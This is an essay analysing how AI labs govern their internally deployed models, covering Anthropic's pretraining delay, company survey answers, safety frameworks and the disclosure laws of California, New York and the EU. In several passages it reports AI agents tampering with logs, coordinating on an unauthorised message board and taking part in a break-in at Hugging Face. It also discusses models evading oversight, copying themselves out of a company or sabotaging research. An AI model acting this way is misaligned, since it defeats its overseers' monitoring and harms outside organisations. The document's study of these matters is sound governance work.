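Anthropic adopted the third version of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, the same month its staff began using Mythos Preview. Earlier versions required the company to decide which "AI Safety Level", or set of safeguards, a model needed. The new version puts more weight on regular reports about overall risk. Anthropic also dropped its commitments to pause regardless of whether its competitors did.

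Mowshowitz found the same attitude in the October prospectus. He took it to mean that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did.

A month later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The announcement came in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to his September essay calling for slower AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies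 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. Staff had waited only 24 hours to use Mythos Preview. The new rule leaves more time to find rare problems before a model helps to build its successor, but it applies only to capabilities research, while the 24-hour hold kept the model out of coding agents for any kind of work. Many of the known failures of Mythos Preview arose in ordinary tasks, such as preparing code for a colleague or shutting down a test, which are not necessarily capabilities research.

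The delay does not restore the commitment Anthropic gave up in February. Under a commitment, outsiders know in advance when a company must stop and can object if it carries on, whereas a voluntary delay depends on the managers' judgment at the time, and they can shorten or skip the next one. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but the company itself would decide whether that point had come.

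The delay may also have slowed Anthropic less than its length suggests, because the company's smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), also of the group, called the essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but argued that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Even if the delay barely slowed Anthropic's progress, it could be worthwhile if it leaves the new model's weights much harder to steal.

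### Possible reasons for the delay

Fear of losing customers is a possible cause of the delay, but the evidence for it is indirect. Safety is central to Anthropic's brand, and a theft or another break-in could damage that brand among the businesses that provide most of its revenue. Amodei, however, cited security and alignment as his reasons, and Anthropic has an interest in preventing theft whatever its customers think.

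Shareholders could not have vetoed the delay, because the founders can outvote them on most matters and an independent trust can appoint most of the board. The company's legal purpose includes the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", so its directors can defend a precaution that lowers profits. This structure allowed Anthropic to wait but doesn't explain why it wanted to, since the founders could use the same votes to go faster. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

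Politics may have contributed to the delay. California had sued OpenAI two weeks before the essay appeared, so every laboratory could see what a serious accident might lead to. California, New York and the European Union already require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues. A six-week delay goes further than these duties. Amodei was also asking for new laws. His proposals, listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), include compulsory testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company that has just delayed its own training can argue more credibly for such rules, which would also slow its rivals if they passed.

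Employees also put pressure on Anthropic. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher left the company before the share sale, warning that frontier laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic relies partly on its reputation for safety to recruit people, and it could lose some of them if they stopped believing that reputation.

Conviction is the simplest explanation, and some of Anthropic's earlier behaviour supports it. The company introduced the 24-hour review when nobody outside the company could have demanded it, and it searched for break-ins that the victims had not noticed. But those actions also protected its own systems and legal position. Conviction also has not reliably produced good practice. Anthropic left the contractors' filters off for eleven months, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August report described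 an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

The evidence therefore most strongly suggests that the founders acted out of conviction and had the power to do so. Self-protection and politics are plausible additional motives. Customers may have made caution more attractive, but the known facts would look much the same if customers had played no part.

### The share sale as a test

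On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitments. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

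The sale went ahead anyway. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Investors did not abandon Anthropic because of the statement, but it may still have had a smaller effect. An event study is impossible on a company's first day of trading, because its shares have no normal pattern to compare against yet. New shares also often rise on the first day, because the banks that run the sale tend to price them low. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so a loss of 1% would have been about $15 billion, and nobody could have detected it within a 17% rise.

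The statement also contained little that was new to investors. Anthropic had warned them three weeks earlier that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and its change of policy had been public since February. The banks had probably collected many of the orders before the statement appeared. Some buyers may even have agreed with the signatories, since a person can think a company is dangerous and still expect its shares to rise, particularly if strangers would bear most of the harm.

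Investors had some leverage in the sale, even without the votes to control the company. Each dollar off the offer price would have cost Anthropic and the other sellers a combined $980 million. But that leverage would encourage safer handling of internal models only if investors cared enough about it to pay less for shares in a company that lacked it, and nothing in the sale suggests that many did.

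The delay announced on 30 November offers a slightly better test, because by then the shares had a market price. They had fallen below $83 within a week of the listing, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December they stood about 45% above that level. There was therefore no lasting sell-off after the delay. But the price was volatile, and during the same days investors learned that OpenAI's growth had stalled, which was good news for Anthropic, its main competitor. The delay could have lowered the price by several per cent without anyone being able to tell.

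## Do labs that sell to consumers treat internal models differently?

The events at OpenAI and Anthropic had so many possible causes that neither company's history shows how much customers contributed to them. Comparing several developers might show more. If dependence on consumer revenue restrains labs, those with the largest consumer businesses should have the strictest rules for models that only their staff can use.

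Any comparison of how labs treat internal models has to rely on what the companies choose to reveal. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that anyone can try a model once it is on sale, but outsiders cannot examine internal use. Internal models tend to have fewer safeguards than commercial ones, and staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request.

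### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies' safety practices twice a year. Its staff collect public documents and send each company a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest questionnaire had 35 questions, three of them about internal deployment.

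Those three questions concern "broad" deployment, in which many teams use a model for their normal work. The institute asks whether outside safety tests finished before that stage, how much testing the company requires first, and which safeguards it uses, such as keeping records of all internal use for at least 30 days. The suggested answers about the amount of testing range from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release.

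The Future of Life Institute surveyed seven AI companies, and three replied in July 2025: OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists no response from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind or Meta. xAI said it had no formal requirements for internal deployment, though it kept logs. Zhipu reported formal requirements that were less strict than those for a release, and five safeguards, including live monitoring. OpenAI referred to its frontier safety policy, which requires extra safeguards during development for models with "Critical" abilities. It had no such models, so this rule did not yet restrict anything its staff were using.

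Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the November 2025 survey, bringing the total to five of eight companies. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute as a win for transparency. The answers about internal deployment still lacked detail. OpenAI repeated its earlier reply about Critical models and told the institute that outsiders had finished their tests only after broad internal deployment. One company, presumably xAI again, reported no formal requirements, while another said it put equal effort into managing the risks of internal and external deployment. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised Z.ai for arranging outside tests before widespread internal use.

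Five of the nine companies responded for the July 2026 edition. Meta answered for the first time and xAI stopped answering. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral also did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta reported that outside tests of its Muse Spark model finished before broad internal deployment. OpenAI reported that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after broad internal deployment, and the institute advised it to assess the risks of internal use before broad use begins. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the timing. Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests of its latest model.

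The index's summary describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how the timing of outside tests related to internal deployment, but its grading sheets also record an answer from Meta. The summary therefore omits the only company that reported outside testing before internal deployment.

### The limits of self-reporting

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

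A lab's answer about monitoring can be true and still give the wrong impression. In spring 2026, OpenAI told the institute that a monitoring system covered all its standard internal uses of coding agents. By 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, agents in OpenAI's training runs were already using their unauthorised message board. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in a month later also ran without this kind of monitoring. OpenAI may have answered accurately, because the question was about broad internal deployment and the failure happened during training and testing.

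A company can also seem less careful than it is. Anthropic told the institute that it took a "nuanced rigorous approach" to internal safeguards, which depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. That answer gives almost no detail, but Anthropic's system card describes the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in detail. Z.ai ticked four specific safeguards on the form in 2026, so it would look stricter than Anthropic to someone who read only the survey. Nobody outside either company can check how well the safeguards work.

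The companies that answer may also differ from those that don't. A company with weak rules has a reason not to answer, and xAI stopped answering after reporting that it had no formal requirements. But a company with good rules may also decline to answer, to keep its security measures secret.

### Published policies compared

More companies have published frontier safety policies than the survey covered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence are not on the list.

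The table combines these policies with the survey answers and the rules OpenAI and Anthropic announced in November 2026. "Silent" means the company has made no known public statement on the point, though it may have an unpublished rule or practice.

| Developer | Main funding | Does its safety policy cover internal deployment? | What must come before staff use? | Do outsiders test before broad staff use? |
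|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly consumers at the start of 2026, mostly businesses by August | Yes | A review, under rules of November 2026 | Not for GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising | Partly, for models that reach a set level of ability | A risk assessment at that level; timing unclear | Silent |
| Meta | Advertising | Yes | Regular risk assessments; timing unclear | Yes, for Muse Spark |
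| Anthropic | Business sales | Yes | A 24-hour review for Mythos Preview; a 14-day wait, on trial, before capabilities research | Silent for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud services | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Its owner, SpaceX, and sales of its Grok models | No public plan found by June 2026 | No formal requirements in July 2025; no survey answer in 2026 | Silent |
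| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer | No published policy | Silent | Silent |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | No known policy | Silent | Silent |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in April 2026, sets a warning level for "stealth and situational awareness", meaning a model's ability to evade oversight and understand its own circumstances. When a model reaches that level, the company also considers the risks of using it internally for high-risk work. If it finds them unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The company itself decides what is unacceptable, and the Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

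Meta promises to assess regularly whether internal use of its frontier models could cause a catastrophe and to give the authorities a summary "as appropriate", with an earlier update if a model's abilities increase unusually fast. Meta's policy covers internal use more explicitly than Google DeepMind's, but reporting to the authorities does not by itself delay or restrict anything. The institute's reviewers also criticised Meta for not disclosing its risk thresholds and for giving its board no power over deployment decisions.

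Microsoft grades models from low to critical risk for their ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously, including in AI research. Its policy also sets conditions for halting development, according to METR. A halt could stop a dangerous model before staff used it widely, but it is unclear whether Microsoft requires a separate check before wide internal use.

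xAI sets numerical limits for malicious use and loss of control. METR's comparison found neither conditions for halting development nor a schedule for testing in its policy, and the institute's reviewers considered its limits "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected them to decisions about deployment. xAI has also published a separate framework to comply with California law, according to Longterm Wiki's *xAI*. The law may therefore have prompted at least one of xAI's published safety documents.

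DeepSeek has no published safety policy and has not answered any of the three surveys. But it lets anyone download its models and has released versions saved partway through training. Outsiders can therefore study how a DeepSeek model developed, but only after the company has finished using it privately.

Safe Superintelligence is not in the index. The institute mainly selects companies that have released highly capable models, so a lab without a product usually isn't assessed.

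Despite its detailed rules, Anthropic has not always kept outsiders informed either. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes the policy specialist Dave Kasten, who said that Anthropic's staff had Mythos about a month before the American government knew of it. If so, no government institute could have tested the model before staff began using it, although a private evaluator might have.

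### Looking for the predicted pattern

At first sight, the table gives the restraint hypothesis some support. At the start of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta had large consumer businesses, and xAI at least sold a chatbot to the public on a large social network. Three of these four have published rules that cover internal deployment. Of the other four developers, only Anthropic is known to have such rules.

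With so few companies, however, chance could easily produce this pattern. If consumer revenue had no effect and the four developers with internal rules were a random selection from the eight, the probability that at least three of them would be in the consumer group is 24% (17 of the 70 possible selections). If Microsoft's policy turned out to cover internal deployment too, five developers would have such rules, and that probability would rise to 50%.

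The count also gives equal weight to a partial rule at Google DeepMind and a detailed one at Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI have described their internal precautions in the most detail, and by late 2026 both earned most of their revenue from organisations. Ranking labs by detail would therefore put the labs that sell mainly to organisations first, although OpenAI wrote most of its detailed rules only after the Hugging Face break-in.

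OpenAI is the hardest case for the restraint hypothesis to explain. Consumers still provided most of its revenue at the start of 2026, yet it let its staff use GPT-5.5 broadly before outsiders had finished testing it. The institute also asked companies whether they had a written policy of telling the authorities about any model that proved unacceptably dangerous, even one they would never release. OpenAI said it had none. xAI also sells to consumers and has published very little about internal use.

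Google and Meta have far more consumer revenue than OpenAI, but they are a poor test of whether customers influence internal AI work. Most of their income comes from advertising in products such as Google Search and Instagram, which few people are likely to give up over an experimental model. In terms of the earlier inequality, V is very large, but r, the share of it they would lose, may be close to zero. Weak internal rules at Google or Meta would therefore not disprove the restraint hypothesis, and strong rules would do little to confirm it.

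Meta's early outside testing is still the best single piece of evidence for the hypothesis, because a company with a huge consumer business accepted a precaution that OpenAI did not. But Meta's answer concerned one model, and whether outside testing finishes before broad internal use can depend on how soon a company's staff want to use the model. Engineers who are waiting for each new version to speed up their work may start using it widely within days, but if they are content with the old version, outside testers may finish first without anyone having planned it.

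Selling to businesses does not reliably lead to strict rules either. Anthropic and Mistral both sell mainly to organisations, but Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the 2026 index, while Mistral, which has no published safety policy, came last. The grades cover many practices besides internal deployment.

Safe Superintelligence publishes little, which is compatible with both the restraint hypothesis and the hurry hypothesis. Supporters of the restraint hypothesis could interpret how little it and DeepSeek publish as carelessness in labs that no customer can punish. But a lab with no customers also has less reason to write documents that reassure them, so Safe Superintelligence could have strict sandboxes without telling anyone. The hurry hypothesis would predict more care there than at OpenAI, because Safe Superintelligence has no product launches to hurry for.

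Labs that sell to consumers may publish more rules because they get more public attention, while treating their internal models no better than other labs do. The count of three against one would then reflect a difference in publicity.

### Why the effect of revenue cannot be isolated

Labs with different sources of revenue also differ in other ways that affect safety, which confounds comparisons between them. The most serious confounder is probably how capable their models are. If every lab began monitoring internal use once its models could break into a computer network, regardless of what customers thought, the labs with the best models would start first. Those labs would probably also have the most subscribers, because people pay for good models. Consumer revenue would then be correlated with strict internal rules without having caused them.

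OpenAI's answers to the institute suggest that a model's abilities matter. In 2025 it mentioned only models with Critical abilities. By spring 2026 it was warning that even a model with "High" hacking skills might succeed in copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research, and that this made internal deployment a concern in itself. OpenAI attributed the change to its models' abilities and did not mention customers. Its April 2025 safety policy already required safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High abilities, so OpenAI may have started discussing the rule when it was about to apply.

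Labs also differ in their founders' beliefs and in size. Anthropic's founders, who can outvote other shareholders on most matters, could have adopted strict internal rules regardless of who the company's customers were. A large company can spread the cost of a monitoring team over more revenue, which would make Google more careful than a small lab even if no user ever threatened to leave.

A lab's country is hard to separate from the laws it operates under. Z.ai told the institute that it had a written policy of notifying regulators about an unacceptably dangerous model, even one it would not release. OpenAI, with many more consumers, had no such policy, and Google DeepMind said only that it aimed to share information in some circumstances. The institute's reviewers attributed Z.ai's overall rating largely to Chinese regulation. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it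 is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal deployment. Companies subject to the same law may therefore disagree about what it requires.

Researchers normally deal with confounding by comparing many companies and adjusting for their differences. Here, a statistical model would have to estimate seven quantities from only eight companies: a baseline and the effects of revenue, ability, founders' beliefs, size, country and law. Such a model would fit almost any data closely, whether or not customers had any influence. Adding Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral would help a little, but two of them are Chinese and none has published a safety policy.

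### Changes within one company

Comparing a company with itself at different times avoids some of these problems, because its founders and home country usually stay the same. In its first safety framework, Google DeepMind said "we would put on hold further deployment or development" if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. In the second version, it said only that its response might involve such a pause. The latest versions contain no such commitment, although the most recent one covers internal deployment more fully.

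Meta's new policy similarly replaced a rule to stop developing a model at the critical risk level with one that allows development to continue with safeguards, while adding loss of control as a risk. Advertising supplied most of Google's and Meta's income throughout, so a change in the type of revenue cannot explain why either company changed its rules. Competition may explain the weaker promises to pause, since the institute's reviewers found that developers increasingly make their precautions depend on what rivals do. Approaching new legal deadlines may explain why the policies became fuller.

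OpenAI's revenue shifted from consumers towards businesses during 2026, and its rules for internal models became much stricter in the second half of the year. If consumer revenue were the main restraint, the rules should have become looser. But the Hugging Face break-in, more capable models and California's investigation all came in the same months, and any of them could have led to stricter rules even as consumers' influence weakened.

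xAI changed owners instead. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion, and a few months later xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time. A lab with a rich parent may worry less about its public reputation, but one missed questionnaire is little evidence of that.

A sudden change in consumer revenue would be more informative if the company's models stayed about equally capable. The ChatGPT boycott in March 2026 came close to this. OpenAI's records could show whether managers spent more on internal monitoring or delayed staff access to new models in the following weeks. Researchers could then subtract any change at Google over the same period to allow for developments that affected the whole industry. This would work only if the two companies would otherwise have changed at about the same rate. Researchers would also need dated internal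 records, because companies publish policies too rarely to show a change within weeks.

Safe Superintelligence could provide another test if it starts selling a product. Its founders' beliefs would probably be the same a month before the launch and a month after. Stricter internal safeguards once it had customers to lose would support the restraint hypothesis, while shortening its tests to meet the launch date would support the hurry hypothesis.

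Researchers could also compare two models inside one company at the same time, one it plans to sell and one it doesn't. The break-ins of 2026 allow a rough comparison of this kind. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and its research prototype in the same poorly monitored test. Anthropic likewise tested commercial models and an internal research model without watching the logs in real time. Neither company seems to have protected its commercial models any better in these tests. Ordinary staff use might be different, since a company has more reason to look for faults in a model that customers will use than in one they will never see.

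## What the law makes companies disclose about models they do not sell

Customers can punish a company only for what they find out, and they learn little about internal models from surveys and voluntary reports. California, New York and the European Union now require some disclosure by law, but most of the information about internal use goes to officials rather than the public.

### California's Senate Bill 53

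The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that builds an equally capable model with less computing power is exempt. A laboratory that sells nothing, as Safe Superintelligence planned, has no customers to lose and also escapes most of the law because it has too little revenue.

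SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a safety policy, called a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

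The law sets no minimum standard for these precautions, but it lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. OpenAI's revenue reaches $1 million in about 13 minutes at the August rate. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### One assessment, from the company to the state

When a large developer gives its engineers a new model and assesses whether their use of it could lead to a catastrophe, it must send a summary of the assessment to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal for submitting these summaries. The developer doesn't have to send the test results behind the summary.

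Summaries are due every three months, unless the company has told Cal OES in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a model can go from first internal use to public announcement between two summaries. The duty also covers only assessments the company has made, so what the state learns depends on how often the company's framework calls for one.

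Cal OES must restrict the summary to staff with a specific need to see it, and journalists and customers cannot obtain it through a public records request. SB 53 requires the agency to review companies' reports of serious incidents, but not their summaries of internal use. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but the law does not require it to cover internal-use assessments.

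Before release, a customer can read the company's framework, which describes its general method but not its findings about the particular model. If the company sells the model, it must publish a transparency report by the day of release, summarising the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework. The summary probably includes the assessment of internal use, although the law does not say so directly. The company may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details. If it never offers the model to outsiders, as with OpenAI's research prototype, it never has to publish a transparency report.

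California came close to making these assessments public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined a draft of SB 53 from that summer that included an "Internal use assessment publication" provision. By September, legislators had replaced publication with confidential summaries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among the changes they made to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while Anthropic supported the bill.

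### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days, even if it involves an internal model. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most incidents count only if they have caused death, injury or a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring or control can count without such harm, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

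A Cal OES official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs, which resembles the deception the law describes, but nobody had died and a catastrophe may have seemed remote. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The public learned of the break-in from Hugging Face and OpenAI, not through the state's reporting system.

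OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). These would include behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, so the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified. OpenAI had already been embarrassed by disclosure, and the change would put its rivals under the same duty. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure.

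Wider reporting might not tell customers more. The public cannot request incident reports, and even the versions sent to legislators may omit what companies consider trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) noted. A customer might learn from the annual report that several incidents had happened, but not which companies were responsible.

### Employees as a second source

SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee can show that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who used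 it, and generally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

California's AI law gives whistleblower protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) found that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Contractors lost their protection, although they can have extensive access, as Anthropic's contractors did while its bioweapon filters were off. An engineer without such safety responsibilities who notices an internal model hiding its work may not qualify either, though an older state law still protects employees generally when they report violations.

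SB 53 protects employees who take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not those who take them to newspapers. The two OpenAI employees might have qualified for protection when they emailed executives about poor monitoring, but the law would not have protected anyone for showing those emails to The New York Times, which is how customers heard about them. Whistleblowers' reports to the state are also exempt from records requests. They can still lead to publicity if the attorney general acts on them, because a lawsuit, such as the one against OpenAI, puts allegations on the public record.

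### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025, and its duties begin in January 2027. Its text on published frameworks is "substantially identical" to California's, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Large developers must also register with the state and renew every two years, so officials know which companies to watch. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too.

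| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes | Yes | Probably, but not explicitly |
| What triggers a report on internal use? | An assessment of catastrophic risk | An assessment of catastrophic risk | Placing a model on the market; later, material changes to it |
| How often? | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months | No fixed interval |
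| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who receives the reports? | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| What can the public read? | The framework, and a report at release | The framework, and a report at release | Summaries, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
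| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European rules have the largest penalties. For OpenAI, a fine of 3% of a year's revenue at the August rate would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Companies can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

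The European rules less clearly cover a model that never goes on sale. The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market, and to AI systems that it puts into service, including for its "own use". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains how these provisions may together cover most internal deployment. A company that connects a model to its own tools and data creates an AI system for its own use, and an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model inside such a system as being on the market. The boundaries of this coverage are untested.

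Even then, officials may learn little about a particular internal model. The Code requires companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, but it requires a detailed report only when they place the model on the market. That report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or test other models. If a model stays inside the company, the authorities mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

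### What the authorities still cannot see

*Internal Deployment Gaps* found that these laws share several weaknesses. California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. A company could argue that a model is still experimental even if hundreds of engineers already rely on it.

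The laws are also written as if a model stays much the same between reports. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the model could be far more capable, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it does not have to reassess the model before the next summary.

Officials can ask about an internal model only if they know it exists. New York's register identifies companies but not their models, and neither state can verify the summaries it receives. By contrast, US nuclear regulators have inspectors at power plants who can access live monitoring data.

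One remedy would be to base legal duties on what a model does, such as working on sensitive infrastructure. Another would be to apply the duties once the total computing power a company has used to run a model passes a set threshold. Officials could check the second rule more easily, but it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

### What companies could publish, and why they might refuse

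Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list questions that a useful report would answer. They cover any model that a developer uses for privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining its core systems, even if customers can buy the same model. They would give priority to four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
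- how far the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- which safeguards apply to the internal models
- what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Their reports would be more useful to customers than what companies now volunteer. For example, a large buyer could compare the share of changes that experts review at two laboratories.

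Charnock and colleagues expect companies to resist disclosure for commercial, security and reputational reasons. Competitors could learn about a new training run from how a company divides its computing power, and might speed up their own research. Attackers or a misaligned model could use a description of the company's monitoring to avoid it. A company may be embarrassed to admit that its models work for long periods without supervision. It may also stop looking for problems if it has to publish whatever it finds.

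Security is a good reason to keep some details secret. California's legislators exempted the reports from public records requests, arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. But a company can reveal what proportion of changes its experts review without explaining how to fool them, and Anthropic publicly described its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing short summaries, delaying the release of commercially sensitive facts, and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

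Their answer to the reputational objection has a drawback for customers. They suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential, which would make companies more open with the reviewers. That may uncover more problems, but only the reviewers and the authorities could then press a company to fix them. Customers would exert pressure by embarrassing the company, which they can't do over a weakness they don't know about.

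Reviewers can also check claims that customers would have to take on trust. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks of internal deployment. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company with more to hide could refuse.

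### Federal access before release

The federal arrangement depends on a model's release. A 2026 executive order asks companies to share powerful new models with the government before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, puts this pre-release period at up to 30 days. Compliance is formally voluntary, but Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and did not allow them back until 1 July.

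The government's 30-day preview is counted back from a model's release date, so a model that is never released has no date to count from. Even when a model does go on sale, staff can start using it before the preview begins. Staff used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before its release, so a 30-day preview would have started 12 days after they got it. Dave Kasten said the government learned of the model about a month after staff got it. If so, the preview would still have informed the government sooner.

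CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration completed the detailed rules in August but did not publish them. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy to obtain information about them. Customers therefore cannot tell which models the government is supposed to examine or what tests they have to pass.

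A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a similar limit. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, even for an internal model. But according to *Internal Deployment Gaps*, it relies on a ban on release for enforcement, which is no threat to a company that doesn't plan to release the model.

A separate White House accord deals more directly with what happens inside companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. They promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding",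 but it is voluntary. Because the auditors report to the board, customers may hear of a problem only if the company decides to tell them.

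## Drugs tested on people but never sold

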